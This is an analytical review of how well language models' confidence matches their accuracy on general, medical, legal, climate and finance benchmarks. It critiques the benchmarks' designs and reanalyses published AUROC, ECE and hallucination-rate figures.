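Some of the difference between general and expert benchmarks comes from features that make models look better calibrated on the general ones. One is the number of answer options. Suppose that, regardless of the number of options, a model can answer 40% of the questions correctly without guessing, guesses at random on the rest, and averages 75% confidence. With two options, its accuracy is 70%, so it is overconfident by 5 points. With four options, its accuracy is 55% and its overconfidence is 20 points. With ten options,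 the figures are 46% and 29 points. With no options, they are 40% and 35 points, assuming that blind guesses never succeed.

The example keeps confidence fixed, which roughly fits Chhikara's results on obscure trivia. Most HLE questions aren't multiple choice, and those that are have at least five options, so lucky guesses raise scores less on HLE than on BoolQ or MMLU.

Models also have an advantage on general benchmarks because many of these tests have been online for years, with their answers, and a model may have memorized some of the questions. Suppose a model would get 80% of new questions right with 90% confidence, but it has memorized 30% of the test and answers those questions correctly with full confidence. Its accuracy on the test is then 86% and its mean confidence 93%, so its measured overconfidence is 7 points, compared with 10 points on new questions from users.

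HLE is now public too, so newer models may gain the same advantage on it. Phan and colleagues keep a private set of questions to check for this. A model that had memorized public questions should do worse on the private ones, and comparing its calibration on the two sets would show how much exposure had helped. In August 2025, Scale AI's leaderboard still had no results for the private set.

### What remains after the filter

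A filtered benchmark is a good test of how a model behaves on questions it is likely to get wrong. It can show, as HLE did, that one model is much more cautious than another with similar accuracy. The comparison is fairest between models that were not used for filtering, but even then, one model may make errors more like those of the filtering models than another does.

Calibration on unfiltered questions can't be calculated from these results without also testing the models on the questions the filter discarded. Suppose two models are both right on 43% of the filtered questions to which they give 90% confidence. If the first model's errors match the filter's as closely as in the worked example, it was perfectly calibrated before the filtering. If the second model's errors are unrelated to the filter's, it was already overconfident by 47 points.

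Even the questions discarded from HLE wouldn't show how well calibrated a model is in professional use, because contributors wrote them to be hard for models to answer. A cardiologist's questions over a month would include routine checks of doses and guidelines along with a few difficult questions. A model could be well calibrated on that mixture and still do badly on HLE. It could also be overconfident on the routine questions, which HLE wouldn't show.

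## What happens in medicine as questions move from licensing exams to specialist practice?

Medicine allows a closer comparison than most fields because researchers can test the same model on the licensing exams that all doctors take and the board exams that only specialists take. Accuracy falls steeply between the two. *MedXpertQA* (Zuo, Qu et al., 2025) lists OpenAI's o1 at 96.0% on MedQA's US licensing questions and 44.7% on a sample of its own harder questions, which include specialist material. A clinic could tolerate this drop if the model's confidence fell by as much (calibration) and was still higher on right answers than on wrong ones (discrimination). Most of the evidence from specialist questions concerns discrimination.

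### Licensing exams

On licensing questions, a model's token probabilities help identify its mistakes, but its stated confidence barely does. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 2,522 questions from MedQA. Each model chose a letter and stated its confidence from 0 to 100, and the researchers recorded the token probability of that letter. Typical stated confidence ranged from 90 for Llama 3.1-70B to 100 for GPT-3.5, which got about 60% of the questions right.

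Stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.70, depending on the model, while token probability had one between 0.70 and 0.87. GPT-4o scored highest on both. When its token probability rounded to 100%, 98% of its answers were right, compared with 66% of the rest. The best cut-off for its stated confidence gave a weaker split, 95% against 79%. Bentegeac and colleagues chose the cut-offs on the same questions, which makes both splits look slightly better than they would on new questions. The two measures differed much less in calibration. GPT-4o's Brier score was 0.09 with token probability and 0.10 with stated confidence, and some of the larger models had a lower calibration error with stated confidence.

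Newer models state their confidence more accurately on questions of about this level. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 undergraduate-level questions from MedMCQA, 100 from each of 20 subjects. All six got between 84% and 92% right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest ECE, 0.060, followed by GPT-5 with 0.063. GPT-4o had the highest, 0.127. Gemini 2.5 came second for accuracy but fifth for calibration, because it was overconfident. ECE varied about threefold between subjects.

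The best of these models may be better calibrated than the figures suggest, because Boie and colleagues calculated ECE on 100 questions at a time and averaged the results. On samples of that size, a perfectly calibrated model that gave 90% confidence to every answer would still have an average ECE of about 0.024, and spreading the answers over several bins would raise it. The prompt could also have distorted the results. Boie and colleagues told the model that it was an experienced physician, a kind of instruction that raised confidence in the tests by Xu and colleagues, and asked it to rate its "uncertainty" on a scale where 100 meant certain.

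### Specialty exams

*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) used questions somewhat closer to specialist practice. The 655 questions came from 2023 exams in internal medicine, obstetrics and gynecology, psychiatry, pediatrics and general surgery. GPT-4 reworded each question twice, bringing the total to 1,965, and two physicians checked a fifth of the rewordings. For each question, twelve models each divided 100% of their confidence among the four options.

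Across the twelve models, average confidence was 76.1% for right answers and 74.4% for wrong ones. The table shows six of the models. Its last two columns are in percentage points and are calculated from the published averages.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence | Confidence when right minus when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 63.0% | −10.8 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4 | 66.0% | 84.1% | 18.1 | 1.2 |
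| Llama-3-70B | 63.4% | 57.3% | −6.1 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2-72B | 57.8% | 57.7% | −0.1 | 2.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.0% | 82.3% | 33.3 | −1.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 46.0% | 75.5% | 29.5 | −1.9 |

Omar and colleagues emphasize that the weaker models tended to be more confident. Four of the twelve models were underconfident, with mean confidence at least 3 points below their accuracy. Qwen2-72B's mean confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy, but it was only 2 points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong.

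When Bentegeac and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a single confidence number, it stated at least 90% on typical licensing questions. On the specialty exams, it had to divide 100% among four options, and it was underconfident, with a mean confidence of 63%. Its accuracy fell less, from 89% to 74%, although models usually lower their confidence too little on harder questions. The change of prompt most likely explains the larger fall in confidence, since giving every option a share leaves less for the model's answer. The two studies therefore can't show whether GPT-4o becomes more or less overconfident as medical questions become more specialized.

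The studies do agree that stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones poorly. If GPT-4o's confidence scores followed normal distributions with the spread that Omar and colleagues report, the 5.4-point difference in confidence between right and wrong answers would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.60, compared with 0.70 on licensing questions.

### The collapse on MedXpertQA

The sharpest contrast comes from *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, 500 questions from each of three tests. They measured its confidence by the margin, the token probability of its preferred option minus that of its second choice.

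They also tested retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the best matches to the prompt. A system can save time by retrieving only when the model seems unsure. This works if the model is less confident on the questions where the documents would help.

| Test | Options | Accuracy | AUROC of the margin | Accuracy with retrieval | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
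| MedQA | 4 | 72.2% | 0.781 | 74.6% | +2.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, health and biology | 3–10 | 80.8% | 0.891 | 79.4% | −1.4 |
| MedXpertQA | 10 | 14.8% | 0.506 | 26.0% | +11.2 |

The AUROC on MedQA is well within the range that Bentegeac et al. found for token probabilities. On MedXpertQA, where retrieval helps most, it is no better than chance. She et al. call this a paradox, because the model's confidence could guide retrieval on MedQA, where retrieval achieves little, but not on MedXpertQA, where retrieval would almost double the number of right answers.

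They repeated the MedXpertQA test on 200 questions with five confidence signals:

- The probability of the preferred option had an AUROC of 0.394.
- The margin scored 0.391.
- The entropy of the option probabilities, which is low when one option dominates, scored 0.390.
- Answer consistency over five random samples scored 0.522.
- Stated confidence on a scale from 1 to 5 scored 0.391.

The safest reading of the MedXpertQA results is that the signals are no better than chance. She and colleagues describe four of them as anti-predictive, since an AUROC below 0.5 means that the model was more confident when it was wrong. The sample is too small to support that description. It contains only about 30 right answers, so chance alone could move the AUROC by about 0.11 in either direction. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. The margin's AUROC on MedXpertQA is 0.506 in the main results, 0.45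 in a second comparison and 0.391 in the 200-question test, and on MMLU-Pro it is 0.891 in one place and 0.83 in another.

She and colleagues also use "calibration" to mean AUROC and report no calibration error. Their results therefore show that the model's confidence stopped separating correct answers from wrong ones, but not how overconfident the model was.

### How much of the collapse is guessing?

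With ten options and 14.8% accuracy, many of the right answers must have been lucky. Suppose the model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and picks at random on the rest. Then

$$k + \frac{1-k}{10} = 0.148, \quad \text{so } k \approx 0.053.$$

The model knows about 5.3% of the answers and gets another 9.5% by luck, so guesses make up about 64% of its right answers. Even perfect self-knowledge couldn't tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one. The answers the model knew would outrank every mistake, while its lucky guesses would tie with the mistakes, and ties count as half:

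$$\text{AUROC} = 0.36 \times 1 + 0.64 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 0.68.$$

The same calculation for MedQA, with four options and 72.2% accuracy, gives a maximum AUROC of about 0.94. The expected maximum therefore fell by about 0.26 between the two tests, and the model's actual AUROC fell by 0.275. She and colleagues reject low accuracy as the explanation because 14.8% is well above the 10% expected from guessing. But with accuracy that close to 10%, many of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses, which confidence can't distinguish from wrong answers.

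Guessing still doesn't fully explain the AUROC of 0.506 on MedXpertQA. With 74 right answers among 500, its 95% interval runs from about 0.43 to 0.58, which excludes 0.68. The model achieved nearly two thirds of the possible improvement over chance on MedQA, but almost none of it on MedXpertQA. An AUROC above 0.68 is also possible, because a model that could rule out six of the ten options on some questions would guess better on those questions and could be more confident in its answers to them.

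Larger models provide a better test because they guess less. She and her colleagues asked five of them to state their confidence on 200 questions from each test. The last column shows the result of applying the guessing calculation to each model's accuracy on MedXpertQA.

| Model | MedQA accuracy | MedQA AUROC | MedXpertQA accuracy | MedXpertQA AUROC | Highest AUROC if only guessing limits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
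| Qwen3.7-Plus | 94.5% | 0.869 | 57.5% | 0.614 | 0.96 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.0% | 0.842 | 45.0% | 0.538 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.0% | 0.542 | 41.0% | 0.408 | 0.92 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 87.0% | 0.815 | 31.0% | 0.532 | 0.88 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 91.0% | 0.461 | 30.5% | 0.493 | 0.87 |

Each MedXpertQA figure could be off by about 0.08 by chance, which is too little to explain how far all five models fall below what they could reach if guessing were the only limit. Qwen3.7-Plus answered more than half the questions correctly, but its confidence was only slightly informative about which answers were correct.

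The fall in AUROC is convincing for Qwen3.7-Plus, GLM-5.1 and MiniMax-M2.5, but less clear for the other two models. Kimi-K2.6's confidence was already uninformative on MedQA, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's was little better. These MedQA figures rest on very few mistakes, though. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made eight, and moving one of them from the bottom of its confidence ranking to the top would lower its AUROC by 0.125. Even for Qwen3.7-Plus, the fall depends on which benchmark is the starting point, because its AUROC was already down to 0.649 on the MMLU-Pro questions, where it was 93.5% accurate.

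### What the filter removed

Zuo and colleagues built MedXpertQA to be hard, and their method probably lowers AUROC directly. They began with 26,675 text questions from licensing exams, textbooks and the board exams of 17 US specialties, and ended with 2,450 for testing. They first used records of human answers to drop the questions people found easy. They then ran three small models four times each on every remaining question, and dropped any question that at least one model got right all four times. Finally, they used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to reword the questions and add wrong options to make ten, and licensed physicians reviewed the results. Senior medical students and trainees preparing for licensing exams had averaged 42.6% on the original versions, which had fewer options.

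When confidence is measured by answer consistency, a model that answers a question correctly four times out of four is confidently right. The filter removed such questions and kept those on which a small model gave the same wrong answer four times.

In an invented example, a model gives high confidence to 600 of 1,000 answers and gets 540 of them right. It gives low confidence to the other 400 and gets 160 right. Its AUROC is 0.79. A filter then removes 95% of the questions the model answered correctly with high confidence, and no others. On the remaining 487 questions, the model's AUROC is 0.47, although its answers and confidence scores have not changed.

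The example overstates the effect because it filters questions by the model's own answers. But one of the three small models was Qwen2.5-7B, which is closely related to the model that She and colleagues studied most closely, and the two probably do well on many of the same questions. The effect should be weaker for the five newer models, but it won't disappear, because large models also tend to be correct and confident on questions that a small model reliably gets right.

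MedXpertQA therefore differs from MedQA in at least four ways: the knowledge required, the difficulty, the number of options and how the questions were selected. The specialty exams that Omar and colleagues used had four options, and their questions were not selected to be hard for models. GPT-4o's discrimination on those exams seems to have been only moderately worse than on licensing questions, if the rough estimate of 0.60 is right, so the near-total loss of discrimination on MedXpertQA may be due more to the benchmark than to specialist medicine.

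*Just how sure are you?* (Senoglu, Toschi et al., 2026) tested MedGemma, a small medical model from Google, on the five-option image questions of MedXpertQA. The model's accuracy was 23.8% and its AUROC 0.486. Special training cut its calibration error (ECE) from 0.656 to 0.184 but raised its AUROC only to 0.514. Accuracy was so close to the 20% expected from guessing that even confidence scores that perfectly separated known answers from guesses would have given an AUROC of only about 0.6. The test is therefore a poor measure of how well the model's confidence separates the two. It does show that calibration error can fall sharply without making a doctor better able to spot the model's mistakes.

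A model's confidence can still be informative on hard medical questions, at least when they come from ordinary exams. *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA* (2026) used only the exam questions from MedQA and MedMCQA that produced the most disagreement. Several copies of a 7-billion-parameter model acted as specialists and checked their own reasoning. This cut ECE by 74%, to 0.091, on 250 MedQA questions and raised AUROC by up to 0.108 on 100 MedQA questions. On MedMCQA, accuracy didn't improve, but the system still gave lower confidence to its wrong answers.

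### Retrieval without a useful signal

A rule that retrieves documents only when confidence is low cannot work if confidence no longer distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones. She et al. tried thresholds for the margin from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and kept the one with the best accuracy. This favored the rule, because a clinic would have to fix its threshold in advance. On MedXpertQA, the best threshold was one that retrieved documents for every question.

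They then tried to repair the margin. The paper counts five correction strategies, but one of the five is the uncorrected margin, which leaves four:

| Correction | AUROC on MedXpertQA (0.506 before) |
|---|---|
| Reverse the ranking | 0.494 |
| Replace each margin by its rank and stretch the ranks towards the extremes | 0.506 |
| Weight each question by how closely it resembles MedQA questions | 0.503 |
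| Combine the stretched ranks with the weights | 0.507 |

None of the corrections helped, because an adjustment can't create a ranking that didn't exist. Weighting by resemblance to MedQA also lowered AUROC on MMLU-Pro from 0.891 to 0.160. After each correction, the best policy on MedXpertQA was still to retrieve every time.

The benefit of retrieval looks reliable, although its exact size is uncertain. She et al. report that retrieval turned 66 wrong answers into right ones on MedXpertQA and 13 right answers into wrong ones. That is a net gain of 53 questions, or 10.6 points, but the accuracies imply 11.2. For MedQA, the counts imply a gain of 1.2 points and the accuracies imply 2.4. In the 200-question test, the best signal reached 19.0% accuracy, against 27.0% for constant retrieval, but a search over all thresholds should have included constant retrieval and therefore matched its accuracy.

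The documents came from MedQA's training set, so it is odd that this licensing-exam material helped a great deal on supposedly specialist questions and very little on licensing questions. One possible reason is that Zuo and colleagues drew on licensing exams as well as specialty boards, so the search may sometimes have found an earlier version of the question or a very similar one. If so, a hospital that searched ordinary medical literature might gain less.

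She and colleagues recommend retrieving by default when nobody has tested a model's confidence in the relevant field. This is sensible when an unnecessary search only wastes time. Their evidence comes mostly from one 32-billion-parameter model, because for the five larger models they report AUROC and accuracy without retrieval, but not whether retrieval improved accuracy.

### Confident mistakes on questions that need no specialist

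Models can fail medical questions that don't require specialist knowledge. For *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (2025), Kim, Podlasek and colleagues wrote 100 questions in which familiar wording suggests a familiar answer but one detail rules it out. In one, a patient takes a blood thinner, which would usually raise concern about a brain bleed, but the patient was born without a brain. About half the questions let the test-taker ask for more information. A panel of three physicians kept only questions that at least two of them considered reasonable for a new medical graduate.

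Five physicians averaged 66%, while the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52% and o1 scored 48%. o1's answer to a question about a patient whose blood pressure couldn't be taken in the usual places included the false claim that special cuffs can measure it on the forehead.

Kim and colleagues measured a model's confidence by how consistently it gave the same answer over 15 runs. They changed the patient's age by up to ten days in each run to vary the prompt without affecting the medical problem. The leading models were overconfident, and the smaller ones more so. Accuracy and Brier scores were both much worse than on 254 clinical questions from MMLU-Pro. Brier scores reflect accuracy as well as calibration, but plots of confidence against accuracy also showed the overconfidence.

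This is some of the best medical evidence that familiar wording inflates confidence. It needs the same caution as results from a filtered benchmark, because the authors wrote the questions to trigger this mistake. They also acknowledge that doctors are unlikely to meet such cases. But the questions weren't simply unfair to models. On the 20 that most of the physicians got wrong, DeepSeek-R1 was reliably right on nine and reliably wrong on eight.

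### When the right answer is missing

An exam guarantees that one of its options is correct. A doctor with a list of possible diagnoses has no such guarantee. MetaMedQA, a set of 1,373 medical questions, includes some whose right answer is missing from the options and some that nobody could answer from the information given. Maxime Griot and colleagues used it in 2025 to argue that language models lack the self-knowledge that medicine requires. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) repeated the test with one small model and one much stronger one:

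| Measure | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Mean confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| ECE | 0.276 | 0.062 |
| AUROC | 0.582 | 0.819 |
| Missing answers recognized | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Unanswerable questions recognized | 25.9% | 56.2% |

GPT-5.5's stated confidence was better calibrated and far more informative, so the general claim that models lack self-knowledge is out of date for questions like these. But the model failed to identify about a third of the questions whose correct answer was missing and nearly half of the unanswerable ones, and its confidence in its wrong answers was still high on average. Its ECE can be as low as 0.062 despite these failures because most of the questions are ordinary ones that it answers correctly.

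*CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical journal *JAMA*'s clinical challenges, which describe complex real patients. It replaced the right answer to each question with "None of the above", which made that option the correct choice. On average, models chose it least often on the *JAMA* cases. When the other options were three wrong diagnoses, GPT-4o chose it about 30% of the time and GPT-5.2 about 50%.

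The wording of the option mattered as much as the case. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" only 25% of the time, the same as picking at random from the four options, and "I need assistance" 20% of the time. Larger models found the right answer more often when it was present, but their ability to reject wrong answers improved less. Kadavath and colleagues saw a similar problem in 2022, when a "none of the above" option worsened the calibration of a model that was otherwise well calibrated.

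These rates measure what a model chooses, not how confident it is. GPT-5.2 might have picked a wrong diagnosis with 40% confidence, in which case a clinic that sent low-confidence answers to a doctor would have caught the mistake. The experiment also doesn't separate how much harder the *JAMA* cases were because they were real from how much harder they were because the model had seen fewer questions like them. It does suggest that listing options pushes a model towards choosing one of them, but removing the options doesn't solve the problem. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, found a larger confidence gap when models answered in their own words than when the question limited the possible answers.

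A radiology test called RadLE-C also compared recent frontier models with radiologists. Sixteen models diagnosed 200 cases, rated their confidence from 0 to 4 and could answer "I don't know". Correct diagnoses earned points according to the model's confidence. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000 and the best model scored 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. Because the score combines accuracy with confidence, the gap could mean that the models recognized fewer diseases, were too sure of their mistakes, or both.

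## Does the conclusion change from one field or specialty to another?

Testoni and Calixto broke down the results of ten open models by medical specialty. Six common specialties, including cardiology, neurology and pediatrics, have 145 questions each, from MedQA and MedMCQA. Five less common ones (biomedical engineering, clinical laboratory science, clinical psychology, occupational therapy and speech-language pathology) have 940 questions in total, from mock tests and practice exams. The researchers also used a language model to sort all 1,810 questions into six types, such as diagnosis, treatment and definition. Their main confidence score was semantic entropy over ten answers to each question.

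The most accurate model differs between specialties. Two reasoning models, s1.1-32B and DeepSeek-R1-70B, each led in four specialties, the biomedical model OpenBioLLM-70B led in two, and Llama-3.1-70B led in one. Many of these leads are tiny. In infectious diseases, for example, s1.1-32B beat DeepSeek-R1-70B by half a point, a difference of less than one question. No model with fewer than 32 billion parameters made the top three in any specialty.

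Mistral-7B answered between 70% and 79% of questions correctly in four of the five less common specialties, compared with between 40% and 53% in the six common ones. The questions for the less common specialties came from practice exams, which were probably easier than the licensing and entrance exams behind MedQA and MedMCQA, so the comparison largely reflects differences between the exams.

The models' ranking depends much more on the measure than on the specialty. Llama-3.2-3B had the best overall AUROC but poor calibration. It also had the best AUROC on each of the six question types, although it was the least accurate of the seven models compared. One possible reason is that a small model's ten answers vary when it lacks the relevant knowledge, while a larger model is more likely to repeat the same mistake.

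In pediatrics, DeepSeek-R1-70B was more accurate than Llama-3.1-70B (88.6% against 84.8%) but had a worse Brier score (p = 0.05). This is weak evidence by itself, because seven models in ten specialties make 210 possible pairs, and about ten of them would have a p-value that low by chance alone.

OpenBioLLM-70B was the most accurate model on questions about medical procedures, at 71.5%, and the only one above 70%, but it also had the worst calibration and discrimination on them. A hospital that chose it for its accuracy would get the least useful confidence scores. These figures are less certain than those for diagnosis because procedure questions were the rarest type.

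GPT-4.1, which Testoni and Calixto tested separately, shows how much discrimination can vary within one model:

| Specialty | GPT-4.1 accuracy | GPT-4.1 AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical psychology | 93.9% | 0.95 |
| Cardiology | 89.5% | 0.90 |
| Pediatrics | 89.9% | 0.84 |
| Neurology | 87.5% | 0.75 |
| Gastroenterology | 90.1% | 0.75 |
| Clinical laboratory science | 93.2% | 0.71 |
| Speech-language pathology | 31.2% | 0.50 |

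Clinical psychology and laboratory science have nearly the same accuracy but very different AUROCs, so difficulty can't explain the gap. Chance might explain part of it, since the clinical psychology AUROC is based on only six or seven mistakes.

Larger models did much better than smaller ones in every specialty except speech-language pathology, where size made almost no difference. All ten open models scored between 27% and 35% on its four-option questions, and three GPT models scored about 31%. The questions may depend on knowledge that no model has, but a faulty answer key would produce the same pattern, and the published results don't show which explanation is right.

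The calibration figures for the GPT models in this specialty also look wrong. The reported average of ECE and the Brier score for GPT-4.1 is 0.016. A model that is right 31% of the time, with confidence that carries no information, can't have a Brier score below about 0.21, so the average should be at least 0.10. The accuracies and AUROCs are safer to rely on.

### Declining to answer in six fields

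Comparing whole fields requires similar questions in each. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on 6,000 short factual questions covering 42 topics in six domains: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined domain of science, engineering and mathematics. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. An automated system based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the researchers tested them on models from many laboratories to make sure they were hard enough.

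The models had no search tools. The prompt told them that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer. Another model then marked each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. With $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ as the numbers of each, the two main measures are

$$\text{Omniscience Index} = 100 \times \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}.$$

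The index adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and ignores the rest. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't right, which also include partial answers and cases where the model declined to answer.

When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only three models had an index above zero. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%, respectively. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index, 4.8, with 36% accuracy.

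Models from three laboratories led in different domains. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus came first in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 led in business, and xAI's Grok 4 led in health and in the combined science domain. A domain has 1,000 questions on average, so the random selection of questions can move an index by about five points either way, and a narrow lead would mean little.

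The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), leaves out questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on the original. Even so, the best scores are now far higher than at launch. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest index, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 (48) and Claude Fable 5.1 (46).

Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Its index implies that it got 22% of the questions wrong, a hallucination rate of about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate is 11%, and its index implies that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Carbon ranks higher despite having fewer right answers because it declined or gave a partial answer on more than a third of the questions. Carbon's definite answers were right about 93% of the time, compared with 76% for Fable 5.1.

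Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Its index isn't among the top three, so it can't have answered much more than 48% of the questions correctly.

### Why a hallucination rate is not a calibration error

These models never state a probability, so nobody can check whether their 80% means 80%. The hallucination rate depends on what a model knows and on how sure it has to be before it answers. In an invented example, a perfectly calibrated model faces 1,000 questions. It has a 90% chance of being right on 400 of them, 60% on 300 and 10% on the other 300. Three rules for when to answer give very different results:

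| Rule | Right | Wrong | Declined | Index | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 570 | 430 | 0 | 14 | 100% |
| Answer above 50% confidence | 540 | 160 | 300 | 38 | 35% |
| Answer above 80% confidence | 360 | 40 | 600 | 32 | 6% |

The model's knowledge and calibration are the same in every row. The 50% rule gives the best index because an answer with probability $q$ of being right adds $q - (1-q) = 2q - 1$ points on average, which is positive only when $q$ is above one half. But the prompt doesn't include the index's penalty for mistakes, so a model might reasonably follow the more cautious 80% rule, which would be more suitable in a hospital than in a quiz.

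Fable 5.1's rate of 69% and Argon's 4% therefore don't show how well either model is calibrated. Artificial Analysis displays the domain results relative to the best and worst model in each domain. This helps a law firm choose a model for legal facts, but it doesn't show whether models are less reliable in law than in health.

### Predicting how sure the experts are

In climate science and public health, the most relevant study tests whether models can tell how confident experts are in a statement, which differs from what the other studies measure. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) used statements from the reports of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel. The scientists who write these reports label many of their statements as having low, medium, high or very high confidence. The researchers removed the labels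 from 300 statements and asked models to restore them.

Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly restored the experts' confidence labels on 48.7% of the IPCC statements. Three college-educated people without climate expertise averaged 36.2%, and a much smaller model that the researchers trained on other IPCC statements reached 53.7%. Most models overestimated the experts' confidence, especially for statements labeled low or medium confidence. Llama 3 70B's labels were too high by an average of 0.44 steps, where one step is the distance between adjacent labels. Llama 3 8B's labels were almost exactly right on average, but only 41.1% were correct, so its overestimates and underestimates must have canceled out.

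The public health test used 1,053 substances and exposures that the International Agency for Research on Cancer has graded by the evidence that they cause cancer. Without extended reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 66.9% of these grades right, compared with 41.7% of the climate labels. But it overestimated the experts' confidence by 15.6% in public health, compared with 6% in climate. Some longer reasoning made the overestimates larger in both fields. The two grading scales differ too much for a close comparison between the fields.

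When Gemini 2.5 Pro could search the web, its accuracy on the climate labels rose to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to evidence is the main limit. But the published reports print each label right after its statement, so the model may instead have found the labels themselves.

None of this measures calibration in the usual sense, because "medium confidence" describes the quality of the evidence and how much scientists agree, not a 50% chance that the statement is true. A model could restore every label and still be overconfident in its own answers about the climate.

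### Law

Calibration can vary as much within law as it does between fields. The largest study, *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), tested four models on questions about 5,000 cases from each of three levels of US federal court. It measured confidence by how consistent a model's answers were over ten samples. The models date from 2023, so the pattern of results is now more useful than the scores.

All four models were overconfident. PaLM 2 had the lowest overall ECE, 0.057, followed by GPT-3.5 with 0.099, GPT-4 with 0.190 and Llama 2 with 0.421. GPT-4 made the fewest false statements but was third in calibration. The table shows GPT-4's share of wrong answers and its ECE on three kinds of question when the prompt included worked examples.

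| Question to GPT-4 | Supreme Court | Appeals courts | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which court decided the case? | 0% wrong, ECE 0.000 | 49% wrong, ECE 0.345 | 83% wrong, ECE 0.145 |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 80% wrong, ECE 0.454 | 96% wrong, ECE 0.357 | 92% wrong, ECE 0.320 |
| What is the citation? | 69% wrong, ECE 0.191 | 47% wrong, ECE 0.138 | 27% wrong, ECE 0.099 |

*Large Legal Fictions* concludes that calibration is worse for lower courts, but for GPT-4 this is true only on the first question, which is trivial for Supreme Court cases because the citation in the prompt identifies the court. Even on that question, the appeals courts had the highest calibration error. On the other two questions, GPT-4's calibration was best for the lowest courts.

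PaLM 2 ranked first even though it gave wrong citations for 99.9% of appeals cases. Its ECE on these cases was only 0.010 because its sampled citations almost never agreed, so its confidence was close to zero, as was its accuracy. This is good calibration, but a lawyer could learn from it only that they should look for the citation elsewhere.

*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026), a small study from India, tested three newer products on 60 contract disputes with names and places removed. ChatGPT (running GPT-5.2), Meta AI and Perplexity each had to give a verdict and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. ChatGPT gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of at least 9 in 6.7% of the cases (4 of 60), Perplexity in 15.0% (9 of 60) and Meta AI in 31.7% (19 of 60).

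This rate combines accuracy with confidence, so it can't replace a measure of calibration error. It would rise if a product made more mistakes, even if its confidence scores were no less informative. John and colleagues also prompted each product to answer as a senior judge and reach a definite verdict, which they acknowledge may have raised its confidence.

Ten of the cases concerned specific performance, a court order to carry out a contract. Indian judges used to have discretion over whether to grant it, but a 2018 amendment normally requires them to. ChatGPT got 70% of these cases right, Perplexity 60% and Meta AI 50%, while all three scored at least 80% on the basic rules of forming a contract. John and colleagues suspect that the many judgments from before the amendment outweigh the newer law in the models' training. That would be an example of models learning a specialist mistake,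 but ten cases are too few to establish it, and Indian courts haven't fully settled how the amendment applies to older contracts.

### Finance, social science and engineering

The finance evidence comes from narrower tasks. *Op-Fed* (2025) asked models to label passages from meetings of the committee that sets US interest rates, and to state their confidence from 0 to 1. In deciding whether a passage expressed an opinion, Claude Opus 4.1 had the lowest ECE, 0.09, while GPT-5 had 0.20. On a second task, about monetary policy, GPT-5's ECE was 0.14, and the much smaller GPT-5 nano had the lowest, 0.06. These tasks don't test whether a model remembers financial facts, because the passage is in the prompt, so the results are weak evidence of how well calibrated a model would be on a client's tax or accounting question.

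*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) trained three models to judge research in eight social science fields, using four possible verdicts. Average ECE ranged from 0.097 in communication to 0.200 in management. Confidence was also least informative in management, where it was only 0.067 higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones, compared with 0.237 in psychology. Another model in the study was close to chance in every field, with an ECE between 0.584 and 0.660. The field seems to make little difference when a model can barely do the task.

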